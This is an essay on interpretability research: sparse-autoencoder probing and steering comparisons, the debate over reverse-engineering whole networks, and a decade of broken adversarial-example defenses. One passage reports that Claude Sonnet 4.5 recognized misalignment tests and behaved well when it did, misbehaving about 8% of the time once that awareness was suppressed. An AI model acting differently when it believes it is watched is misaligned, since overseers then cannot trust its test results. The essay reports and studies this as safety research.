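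The team measured each probe by the chance that it scores a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. A probe using a single SAE item could not fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 items fitted it and did well on fresh prompts of the same kind, but they generalized worse than the linear probe to new kinds, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

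The team suspected that its SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had not been trained on real chats. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed only about half the gap. The remaining gap was not enormous, and the team reports in its more detailed account that probes with five or more items came fairly close to the linear probe. But an SAE takes much more compute to train than a linear probe, so coming close was only a weak reason to use SAEs.

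SAEs did help at an earlier stage. When Smith and colleagues inspected the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, they found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions. They removed this and similar differences before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probes too. They acknowledge that this slightly biased the comparison against SAEs.

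They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be "a game-changer for interpretability" and speculated that the field had put too much effort into them, but they also wrote, "We do not think that SAEs are useless". They said that the probing results would not have changed their plans without several other negative results, and they left open whether the faults they had found were fundamental or fixable. People who took the post as proof that SAEs had failed overstated its conclusions.

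### Two larger comparisons

One of those other results came from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), who tested probes on 113 classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, such as recognizing front-page headlines or basketball players' names. They asked whether a practitioner who trains several kinds of classifier and keeps whichever does best on validation data would do better with SAE probes among the options. Under ordinary conditions, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly.

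They then made the tasks harder, because they expected SAEs to be most useful when data was poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, or mislabeled up to half of the examples. SAEs did not improve results on average in any of these conditions. On eight further tasks where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example in language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones. Still, the imagined practitioner chose SAE probes for up to 40 tasks in some conditions. Someone could easily write a favorable paper using only a few of those tasks, which is a good reason to distrust success stories based on one example.

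Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, added a test of steering, which means changing a model's activations while it writes so as to bring a chosen concept into its answer. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero. The team also tested how well each method could detect the same concepts in text. These were some of the averages:

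| Method | Detecting the concept (1 is perfect) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE item chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE item chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is simpler than an SAE. Researchers average the activations for texts that contain a concept, subtract the average for texts that don't, and use the result as the concept's direction. This method beat SAEs at both tasks. Asking the model to include the concept beat every other method at steering.

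The last two rows of the table show that the labels caused much of the trouble with detection. When the team ignored the published labels and used labelled examples to pick a feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Picking features this way did not improve steering. Linear probes were even worse at steering than SAEs, so a method can detect a concept very well without being able to control it.

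These three negative results are less independent than they look. All of them used SAEs from the same DeepMind collection, so a flaw in that collection could have affected every result. Kantamneni's team reduced this risk by repeating its main experiments on a Llama model with SAEs from another group. The results also share researchers, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the DeepMind post and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues.

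### What the probing test measured

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected to DeepMind's post. He argued that even a perfect SAE, one that broke activations down into human concepts and left nothing out, might not produce probes that generalized better. In his view, the team had really tested whether classifiers become more reliable when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. This is a hope about interpretability in general, and he thought there had never been a strong reason to believe it. If he is right, the result should lower expectations of interpretability as a whole at least as much as expectations of SAEs.

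Another commenter on Smith and colleagues' post suggested that a model might have its own concept, which the commenter called "schmarmful intent", that overlaps almost entirely with harmful intent as people define it. An SAE that found the model's concept would be working as intended, but could perform worse than a linear probe trained directly on the human concept. A safety researcher trying to understand what the model will do next might care more about the model's concept.

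Nanda replied that people want to use interpretability to detect harmful intent, among other things, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAEs cannot. He would have been content if SAEs had done slightly worse, but he thought the size of the gap implied that they had not found the right concepts. In the post itself, the team concedes part of Marks's point, since they had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe at this task.

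One of DeepMind's smaller experiments largely avoids the objection. The team trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so it could use every item, not just a few. On familiar prompts, it scored only about 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations. On new kinds of prompt, it scored 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned ones. The SAEs had evidently discarded information that mattered for unfamiliar prompts, which is a fault in the SAEs regardless of one's view of sparse classifiers.

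Both teams say they had expected SAEs to help in difficult conditions. In hindsight it can seem obvious that SAE probes would lose, because the sparse code contains less information than the activations it comes from. The teams reported their expectations after seeing the results, so they could be misremembering. But hindsight bias normally makes people remember expecting what happened, so their reports of surprise are more credible than a claim to have known all along.

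### Finding concepts nobody had specified

While these comparisons were going badly, other researchers were using SAEs to discover things. Peng and colleagues argue that the results conflict because the tasks were different. Someone who wants to detect happy tweets or make a model less flattering already knows the concept. They can collect examples of it or ask for it in a prompt, and an SAE is a roundabout way of doing the same thing. But when someone wants to know what makes a headline popular, they don't know which concept to look for, and an SAE can give them a long list of candidates to test.

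In the news headline example, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, picked out the features that predicted how many readers would engage with a headline, and turned these into hypotheses. Their method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic modelling or asking a language model for ideas, and human raters found them more helpful.

In another example, researchers at Anthropic used a close relative of the SAE to study how a model writes rhyming couplets. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". Before the model began the second line, a feature for rabbits and another for words that rhyme with "it" were already active. The model appeared to have planned its rhyme, and the researchers confirmed this by changing the activations. They would have had trouble training a probe for this, because they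 would first have had to guess that the model plans its rhymes.

Mistakes also matter less in discovery than in detection. An item that misses some of the headlines it should respond to is a poor detector, but a researcher can still treat its label as a hypothesis and check it directly against the headlines, without using the SAE again.

This distinction fits the evidence, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing which results were positive and which were negative. By Lakatos's standard, it should get more credit for predicting later results. One later result that fits comes from a test described in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026). Researchers steered a model into answering in a chosen language, and directions taken straight from the activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for directions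 taken from an SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the two methods worked at different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

Peng and colleagues have softened their position since 2025. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites their paper under an earlier title, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 dropped the second half of this advice and mentions increasingly positive results with known concepts. Researchers have also compared SAEs with simple methods less often for discovery than for detection, and Kantamneni's team could find misleading patterns in its datasets without an SAE.

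### New doubts about the measurements

In February 2026 Korznikov and colleagues raised a problem that could affect both uses. They built artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active items. In the more realistic version of the test, where some directions appeared often and most were rare, the SAEs captured about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would usually count as a good reconstruction. But three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones.

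The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. In an easier version where every direction was equally common, it recovered 99.9%, while one of the other designs found three of the 3,200. TopK keeps a fixed number of active items and may do well only when researchers know the right number, which nobody knows for a real language model. In a different artificial test that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, its recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of active items rose from 20 to 50.

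The true directions in real activations are unknown, so Korznikov's team compared ordinary SAEs with versions they handicapped by fixing some of the weights at random values or keeping them close to random values. The handicapped SAEs averaged 0.87 on a standard measure of how well labels describe features, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when probing with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted edits to what a model outputs about a fact. If partly random SAEs can get these scores, we can't conclude from them that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

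The closest matches came from the mildest handicap, which let each direction turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point and so left plenty of room to learn. With the directions completely fixed, the SAEs captured only 58% of the variation, compared with 85% for ordinary ones, and were clearly worse at editing facts. Training therefore achieves something that random directions do not. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

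### A rebuttal on steering

Wu and colleagues suspected that poor labels partly explained the SAEs' low scores in AxBench. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen followed this up in *Steering LLMs?* by labelling SAE items differently. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, and looked for items that were active on posts with a particular tag. With these labels, steering on several of the sites scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA on the same model, about 0.6 out of 2, but prompting still scored higher.

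Their result shows that some SAE items can steer a model much better than AxBench suggested. It does not show that someone with a particular concept in mind is likely to find such an item, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best-matched pairs of items and labels from each site, whereas Wu's team sampled its concepts from a published list. Wu and colleagues say they chose the best steering strength for each concept, so the difference cannot be explained by Jørgensen and Hansen's claim that AxBench used a single strength for all concepts, which could have held SAEs back. Better labels and stricter selection probably both contributed, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

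Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their paper's subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but even they do not recommend SAEs for controlling models in practice. They describe this kind of steering as "an exercise in controlled damage" and see more use for it in checking what an item means.

### Did the field overcorrect?

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Garriga-Alonso thinks researchers have gone from too much enthusiasm for SAEs to too little. He says people now tell him SAEs don't work and imply that he should study something else. He has no obvious stake in defending them, since he says they did not help his own research at all, though he attributes this to working on networks small enough to analyze by hand. He thinks SAEs work moderately well now and could improve a great deal with better engineering or a better theory of how models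 represent concepts.

He is right that "SAEs don't work" is too sweeping. It conflates four questions that Lamsiyah and colleagues separate: whether an SAE recovers the model's real concepts, whether its labels are accurate, whether its features take part in the model's own computation, and whether it helps with a task. A feature can be useful for steering even if its label is wrong. Most of the reversals in opinion since 2023 came when someone answered one of these questions and other people took it as an answer to all of them.

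His case for future improvement is weaker. He argues that finding a model's concepts is the only way to understand it fully, but this supports studying concepts in general, not SAEs in particular. He also suggests that SAEs might start working once someone finds the right theory of concepts. This may be true, but he could say the same after any number of failures. The fine-tuning at DeepMind and the relabelling by Jørgensen and Hansen were better defenses, because each tested an excuse for SAEs' poor results and recovered part of the shortfall.

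The survey's practical advice seems sensible. Someone who already knows what to detect should start with a well-tuned probe, and someone who wants to control a model should first try directions taken directly from its activations. An SAE is worth considering when a researcher needs a large vocabulary of concepts to explore, or can reuse the same SAE for many questions.

### Applying the four questions

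The SAE agenda had a good goal. If SAEs had delivered everything people hoped for in 2023, they would have helped make AI safer, because a complete and accurate account of a model's concepts would make it much harder for a dangerous model to go unnoticed. Marks doubts that complete interpretability would be worth much more than a rough version, but he thinks a partial success would still be valuable.

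The odds also looked reasonable at the start. Researchers had a plausible theory and encouraging results from small models, and they had no established way to list a model's concepts. But Korznikov and colleagues cite mathematical work from 2012 to 2015, on the general problem of splitting data into a few parts, which implies that a method can reconstruct data well without recovering the true parts. This showed only that success was not guaranteed. Trying the idea on a small scale also took little compute. Korznikov's team could train an SAE for Gemma 2 2B in about 12 hours on one processor.

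Researchers were much worse at detecting the agenda's failures. The DeepMind team has since said that it made serious tactical errors while working on SAEs for much of 2024. It judged progress mainly by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of active items, and it found designs that improved this accuracy. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent but was never likely, and nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error meant for finding a model's concepts. The team thinks it learned little about its main question in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, and much more once it tested SAEs on practical tasks.

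This admission was made in hindsight, but it does not depend on how the tests turned out. Somebody could have asked in early 2024 what a smaller reconstruction error would prove, and the lack of an answer would have been just as clear if SAEs had later beaten linear probes. The 2026 experiments with artificial activations make the problem look worse, because they showed that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while missing more than nine-tenths of the true directions.

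DeepMind's effort followed the evidence better than the field's did. Once DeepMind had results, it responded well: it had predicted that SAEs would help, gave them extra training when they did not, published the failure, and cut back within about two months of the AxBench paper. Enthusiasm in the wider field peaked in 2024, when hardly anybody had compared SAEs with simple alternatives on practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for such comparisons in early 2025 and found only a few successes, each based on a single example, and two negative results. The field's effort had clearly grown faster than the evidence, though nobody can say how far it exceeded what was sensible without figures for how many people worked on SAEs.

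On this record, SAEs were a reasonable bet in 2023, but the work of 2024 was badly tested. Linear probes were already familiar and needed few resources, so a team with a small model could probably have run a version of DeepMind's comparison a year earlier. SAEs have not fulfilled the most ambitious hope for them, though they still have a more limited use in discovery. It would be fair to call the months spent improving a measure that nobody could interpret "misdirected", but not the decision to begin.

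## Reverse-engineering whole networks, and the claim that failure was foreseeable

SAEs were one tool in a more ambitious project to recover the full algorithm that a trained network runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes this as reverse-engineering a network's computations into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the project's modern form to a programme that Chris Olah and others set out in 2020. Olah's group treated a network as a collection of meaningful features joined by circuits, which are small groups of connected parts that together do one job.

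Researchers have reverse-engineered very small networks. Neel Nanda and others studied one that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They found that it represented the numbers as waves and combined them using trigonometry. Researchers hoped to eventually do the same for the largest language models.

Supporters wanted a complete account so that they could rule things out. A researcher who finds a deceptive plan inside a model can raise the alarm while understanding very little else about the model, but it is much harder to conclude that a model contains no such plan. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Nanda in July 2025, he said that people might understand 90% of a model and the deception could be in the other 10%. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) summed up the old ambition as reverse-engineering the model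 fully "so we can say for sure there's no deception there".

### DeepMind changes course

At the start of December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing this goal. It now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a "proxy task" on today's models that would show progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first. Its researchers can still follow their curiosity, but they aim to check after about two weeks whether they have found anything that helps with a proxy task.

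The team thought that interpretability's useful results had all come from very incomplete understanding, and that near-complete understanding still looked far out of reach. It suspects that a network has some clear structure behind its main behavior and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, on which researchers have made little progress. By 2025, researchers could also directly study worrying behavior in models that people had only been able to imagine before. The team also thought that very powerful AI might arrive fairly soon, which is a reason against research that takes a long time to produce useful results.

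Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing tests for misaligned behavior. It had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. The researchers compared the model's activations on prompts like "you're in a test" with those on prompts like "you are talking to a real user". They used the difference as a direction for test awareness and subtracted it from the activations while the model took the tests. This partly suppressed the model's awareness, and it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

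That figure does not measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, and Nanda's team considers the tests highly contrived. The team also notes that the direction might have included something related to misbehavior, so subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behavior. It doubts this happened but thinks researchers should check for it.

The example supports the team's new approach more than it counts against the old one. A crude method exposed a problem that the ordinary tests had missed, and SAEs did no better despite the effort spent on them. But the crude method could not show that the model had no other problems, and showing that was the purpose of reverse-engineering it completely. Nanda's team accepts this and says it can't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with time. It wants reverse-engineering to be one bet among many.

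### What the sceptics had written

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, took a harsher view in a comment under the announcement. He had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years and had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* for that reason. He thought the outcome was "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Olah. Hendrycks is the only person who co-wrote all three of the works that the comment mentions.

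The first of the three is *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which Hendrycks wrote with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt. In newsletter notes on the paper, Hendrycks said they had avoided a broad call for interpretability and chosen related problems that were more tractable and neglected, such as making models honest. This supports his account of why he left interpretability out. But leaving a topic off a list is a weak prediction, because nothing that happens later can prove it wrong.

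He was much more specific in June 2022, when *Open problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022) rated research areas from one to three dots. Transparency, their name for this area, got three dots for importance but only one each for neglectedness and tractability. They wrote that the area had always struggled to find a solid approach and had not met its own goals. They also listed more than a dozen criticisms, but warned that they did not necessarily agree with all of them.

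Some of these criticisms look very good now. One was that progress in machine learning depends on metrics and that transparency had none. Nanda's team came to a similar view three years later, after spending months improving an SAE metric it could not interpret. Another was that people worried about deception might do better to detect it directly. The simple probes that beat SAEs at detecting harmful requests are at least loosely consistent with that advice.

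Another criticism has aged badly. Woodside and Hendrycks said the field had failed at tasks such as using transparency tools to find something that another person had secretly built into a model. Sam Marks and colleagues later trained a hidden goal into a model and had other researchers look for it, and Nanda's team counts extracting a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs. The test was easier than a real case would be, because the researchers had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, but the field had still made progress on the task the critics chose.

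In the third work, a May 2025 essay titled *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They doubt that anyone can compress terabytes of numbers into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp without losing the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They advise people to assume that mechanistic interpretability will not work out. This is a definite prediction, but they published it two months after DeepMind cut back its work on SAEs, so it was much less daring than it would have been in 2021.

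Other sceptics had different reasons. *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) suggested that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent may be to run it and watch what it does. If so, studying its insides in fine detail would not give reliable forecasts. Nanda's team gave other reasons for changing course, so this sceptic deserves more credit for the conclusion than for the argument. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) attacked a long list of ways the research was supposed to help. Its author admitted overstating some claims to start a discussion, so it is hard to know afterwards which ones to count.

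### What "foreseeable" would have to mean

When Hendrycks calls the outcome foreseeable, he could mean that somebody predicted it, that the evidence at the time favored the prediction, or that people who disagreed were unreasonable. The first claim is the easiest to prove, and readers who accept it can easily come away believing all three.

Showing that somebody predicted the failure takes a dated statement specific enough that it could have turned out wrong. The 2022 ratings come fairly close, but one dot for tractability is not a probability and has no deadline. Woodside and Hendrycks also gave one dot to research on cooperation between AI systems and to automating moral philosophy, and they wrote that there was a good case for working on every area in their post, including transparency. The ratings look more like advice that the next researcher would do more good elsewhere, and less like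 a forecast that the research would fail.

A sceptic's other judgements also matter. Most ambitious research fails, so somebody who doubts all of it will usually be right without any special insight. Hendrycks was more selective. He and Woodside dismissed nearly all work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's decision. They had good reason, since a 2020 test had found that some of these maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values.

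He also favored an alternative called representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them. He helped develop it, so he was not neutral, but it closely resembles the method that worked on Sonnet 4.5.

Hendrycks's record also has weak points. In 2022 he and Woodside wrote that transparency research had not helped anyone improve models. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), gives a counterexample from 2013, when two researchers used a new interpretability method to find a better image classifier. Hendrycks also seems to have applied his standards unevenly. His list of promising problems included adversarial robustness, although by his own account no model had reached human-level robustness even on handwritten digits. If failing to meet its goals counted against transparency, it should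 have counted against robustness too. A fair assessment would need all his forecasts, and the few we can check here suggest decent judgment but nothing close to certainty.

Whether the evidence favored the prediction depends on which research counts as evidence. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe more than a decade of disappointing results, including those from saliency maps. But Barez and colleagues put saliency maps in a separate branch of interpretability, and nobody making one was trying to recover a network's algorithm. The estimate of how crowded the area was in 2022 also depends on which research it includes. Woodside and Hendrycks mention tens of millions of dollars from DARPA, the US defense research agency, whereas Wiblin says that only a handful of people worked on mechanistic interpretability five years before his 2025 interview.

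So a sceptic in 2021 had good evidence that many popular ways of explaining models were unreliable. But they had much less evidence about whether reverse-engineering would work on large models, because hardly anyone had tried it.

Better evidence came in 2023, when DeepMind researchers studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did one task. After months of intensive work they found a group of components that seemed to be involved, but these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. I would expect a neutral judge to have doubted from then on that anyone would soon understand a large model completely. They could still have expected useful partial results, especially once researchers began using SAEs to find recognizable concepts in much larger models in 2024.

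The arguments from complexity did not depend on any of these experiments, and Hendrycks made several of them in 2022. They work well against the idea that a short summary could explain a large model, but supporters did not need a short summary. Nanda compares his field to biology, where researchers have learned a great deal about organisms that nobody could describe in a paragraph. The argument about unusual cases is stronger, because anyone who wants to rule out deception can't ignore such cases. It also fits what Nanda's team later wrote about the long tail of messy rules.

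To show that those who disagreed with him were unreasonable, Hendrycks would need to establish that no well-informed person could have thought the attempt worthwhile, even with a low chance of success. According to Wiblin's summary, Nanda himself moved from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". If that accurately describes his earlier view, he and Hendrycks may have expected much the same outcome and disagreed only about whether a long shot deserved the effort. The attempt's failure would then do very little to settle their disagreement.

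Supporters also admitted the difficulties. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review by a large group of researchers, stated that many problems had to be solved before most of the benefits could be realized. Some of the support came from outside the field. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires knowing how a system works as a whole, and that AI researchers should seek this knowledge with strategies from the life sciences. They could be wrong, but admiration for Olah does not obviously explain their view.

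Hendrycks may still be right that Olah's reputation drew in too many people. To show this, he would need evidence that researchers or funders discounted bad results because of that reputation, and his comment offers none. His complaint that the approach was too dominant is easier to defend, since Nanda also thinks mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular compared with other alignment research.

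### The complaint that the team gave up too soon

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to the same announcement for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks important science usually comes from curiosity, and that it is almost impossible to predict how a major breakthrough will be useful. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them, and considering only plans they expected to work within ten years. On this view, a team that requires every project to be shown useful on a safety task will tend to miss the most important discoveries.

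Ngo then complained that much of AI safety research seemed to have given up on solving the central problem. He later clarified that he mainly meant other work, which he considered less relevant to alignment than pragmatic interpretability. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from the more incremental work Ngo was criticizing, and that many people sincerely expect it to reduce the risk a great deal.

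Newton and Darwin are a poor sample because we remember them for having succeeded, and nobody uses as examples the many people who followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing important. Ngo's argument could also excuse any agenda, however badly it was going, which is the objection Feyerabend raised against Lakatos. But it does show that the lack of a clear use is not enough to call an agenda misdirected.

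Nanda's team concedes that the most important insights might well come from undirected work and that some of the field should keep doing it, though its members disagree about how much. But the team expects too many researchers to choose undirected work anyway, because they enjoy it, and so would push the next researcher towards practical tasks. Ngo and the team therefore disagree mostly about the right proportion, and neither has much evidence for what it is.

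### Has the ambitious goal failed?

Researchers disagree about whether there is a failure to explain. Leo Gao of OpenAI answered Nanda's team within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), writing that reports of the goal's death "have been greatly exaggerated". He cites as evidence that researchers keep finding simpler circuits that also pass stricter tests of faithfulness, or whether the circuit really accounts for what the model does. Some of this evidence comes from his own work on sparse circuits, which involves training a network with most of its connections set to zero so that there is less to untangle.

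This is real progress, though it changes the problem. We may learn little about the ordinary models companies already use from studying a network trained to be easy to understand, unless companies are willing to train their models that way too.

One commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding was possible, because AI systems absorb more detail about the world than any human mind could hold. The commenter also anticipated the reply that a person might only need to be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. That goal is more realistic, but it is unclear whether it would let anyone rule out deception, since the person would have to know which questions to ask.

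Work on the goal continued in 2026. In a November survey, Barez and colleagues list ambitious interpretability as one of six current research directions. They also say it is unclear whether today's mechanistic methods can adequately address the dangers that ordinary testing misses. The company Goodfire believes it can engineer frontier models that people understand, but it has not yet done so.

The title of a January 2026 post, *AlgZoo: uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters*, suggests how far the field still has to go. Even a small language model like Gemma 2 2B has over a million times as many parameters. Some tiny models may be uninterpreted only because few people have studied them, but it would be hard to argue that the field is close to fully reverse-engineering a large one.

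Not all supporters expected full reverse-engineering to be close by now. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, according to Hendrycks and Hiscott. By that timetable, nobody can declare failure before 2030. The hope that complete understanding would arrive early enough to be the main way of making AI safe has failed so far, but Nanda's team gave up that hope without proof that complete understanding is impossible.

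### Was it a reasonable bet?

Nobody in this dispute seriously questions that reverse-engineering a whole network would be valuable. Even Woodside and Hendrycks gave transparency their highest rating for importance, because people could control models far better if they understood them. The one doubt is whether a complete description of a network would be simple enough for anybody to use.

Reverse-engineering a whole network was unlikely to work, but in 2020 the attempt took up only a handful of people's time. Few had tried it before, there were some encouraging results from small networks, and success would have been very valuable. Trying seems reasonable even for somebody who gave it only a few chances in a hundred.

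The agenda's means of detecting failure were much weaker. In a toy network, researchers can check whether the algorithm they have found predicts everything the network does. For a large model, they had no agreed measure of how much they understood and no deadline for understanding more. The critics of 2022 noticed this before the outcome was known, which makes it their most convincing point.

It is harder to judge whether effort followed the evidence. By Wiblin's account, the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and much of that growth came before anyone had shown that the methods worked on large models. But many of those researchers were doing something less ambitious than full reverse-engineering. Nanda's team says it is hard to tell whether too many people ever worked on full reverse-engineering, since people often discussed it but it is less clear how many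 did it. If only a few dozen did, the bet still looks sensible, but if most of the field did, that was too many, and Hendrycks was right to complain about it in 2022.

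## A decade of work on small image perturbations

For years, researchers working on adversarial robustness published defenses that did not work, even though they have had a precise measure of progress for most of the field's history. Researchers who wanted to reverse-engineer whole networks never agreed on such a measure. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a photograph of a tabby cat that a network labels correctly with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change, the network labels it guacamole with 99% confidence.

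Carlini says this particular mistake threatens nobody. He worries about it because the same weakness could exist in systems whose mistakes matter. By his count, researchers wrote over 9,000 papers on the subject in ten years and made very limited progress on the central problem.

### The standard problem

The best-known version uses CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures in ten classes, such as cats, horses and trucks. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The attacker may change all of them, but none by more than 8. Researchers write this limit as 8/255, about 3% of the full range. They usually assume that the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights.

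A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly no matter which allowed change an attacker makes. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out that this count gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because somebody may later find a better attack.

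Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's task as a formula:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

x is an image, y is its correct label, and θ is the network's weights. δ is the attacker's change to the image, and S is the set of allowed changes. L is the loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on the image. Inside the brackets, the attacker picks the change that makes the loss as high as possible. E is the average of this loss over all images, and the defender picks the weights that make the average as low as possible.

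Mądry's team generated attacks with a method called projected gradient descent. The attacker moves each of the 3,072 numbers a small step in whichever direction increases the loss. If a number is now more than 8 away from its original value, the attacker moves it back to the limit. The attacker repeats this process several times. Adversarial training runs this attack on the training images and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered versions. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that a ten-step attack makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation as usual.

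The attack might miss the worst possible change, so adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. To see how much the attack was missing, Mądry's team started it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The final losses were all close together, which suggested that other attacks using the same kind of information would not do much better.

A certified defense comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the network's answer for a given image, so even an attack nobody has invented yet will fail within that limit. One such method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the network's most common answer. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the limits this method can prove are typically smaller than changes people cannot see. RobustBench, the field's standard leaderboard, lists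 one network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at about the usual limit and an accuracy of only 44.73% on unaltered images.

Mądry's team chose the problem because it specified exactly what a network should withstand. Earlier researchers had blocked particular attacks without being able to say what else their defenses would block. The team described robustness to well-defined attacks as "an important stepping stone towards fully resistant deep learning models". This is reasonable up to a point, since a network that cannot handle changes too small to notice will not withstand an attacker who can do anything. When attacked, their network correctly classified 46% of CIFAR-10 images and more than 89% of images in a simpler set of handwritten digits. They concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach" and invited other researchers to attack theirs.

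### Broken defenses

Other researchers proposed defenses that seemed to need less computation or to be stronger, and Carlini and his collaborators kept breaking them. In 2017 he and David Wagner evaded all ten methods they examined for detecting adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which they wrote with Anish Athalye, covered nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what the three researchers called obfuscated gradients, and they found ways around all seven. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then circumvented thirteen more defenses from three leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

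An attacker who uses gradients follows the local slope towards a higher loss. A defense can make the slope useless, for instance by making it flat or random, without removing the adversarial examples. Standard attacks then fail, and the network looks robust until someone finds another way to estimate which direction raises the loss.

The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed after the defense is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also recommended choosing the best attack separately for each image. Suppose one attack fools a network on 30% of images and another fools it on a different 30%. Testing with either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but an attacker who can use both will reduce it to 40%.

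Researchers had heard this advice by 2020. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) wrote that he had expected the answer to be "undeniably" yes. All but three of the thirteen papers had tried adaptive attacks, but those attacks were too weak. The researchers argued at length that their defenses did more than make the gradients useless, and Carlini found that they did not. His team picked defenses that looked interesting rather than a random sample, so we can't conclude that every defense of the period was worthless, though this is still a terrible record for papers that had passed peer review.

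Carlini partly blamed incentives. Someone who has spent six months building a defense has little reason to try hard to break it, because succeeding would leave them with nothing to publish. Each big conference was also receiving 50 to 100 defense papers, too many for the few people who knew how to check them.

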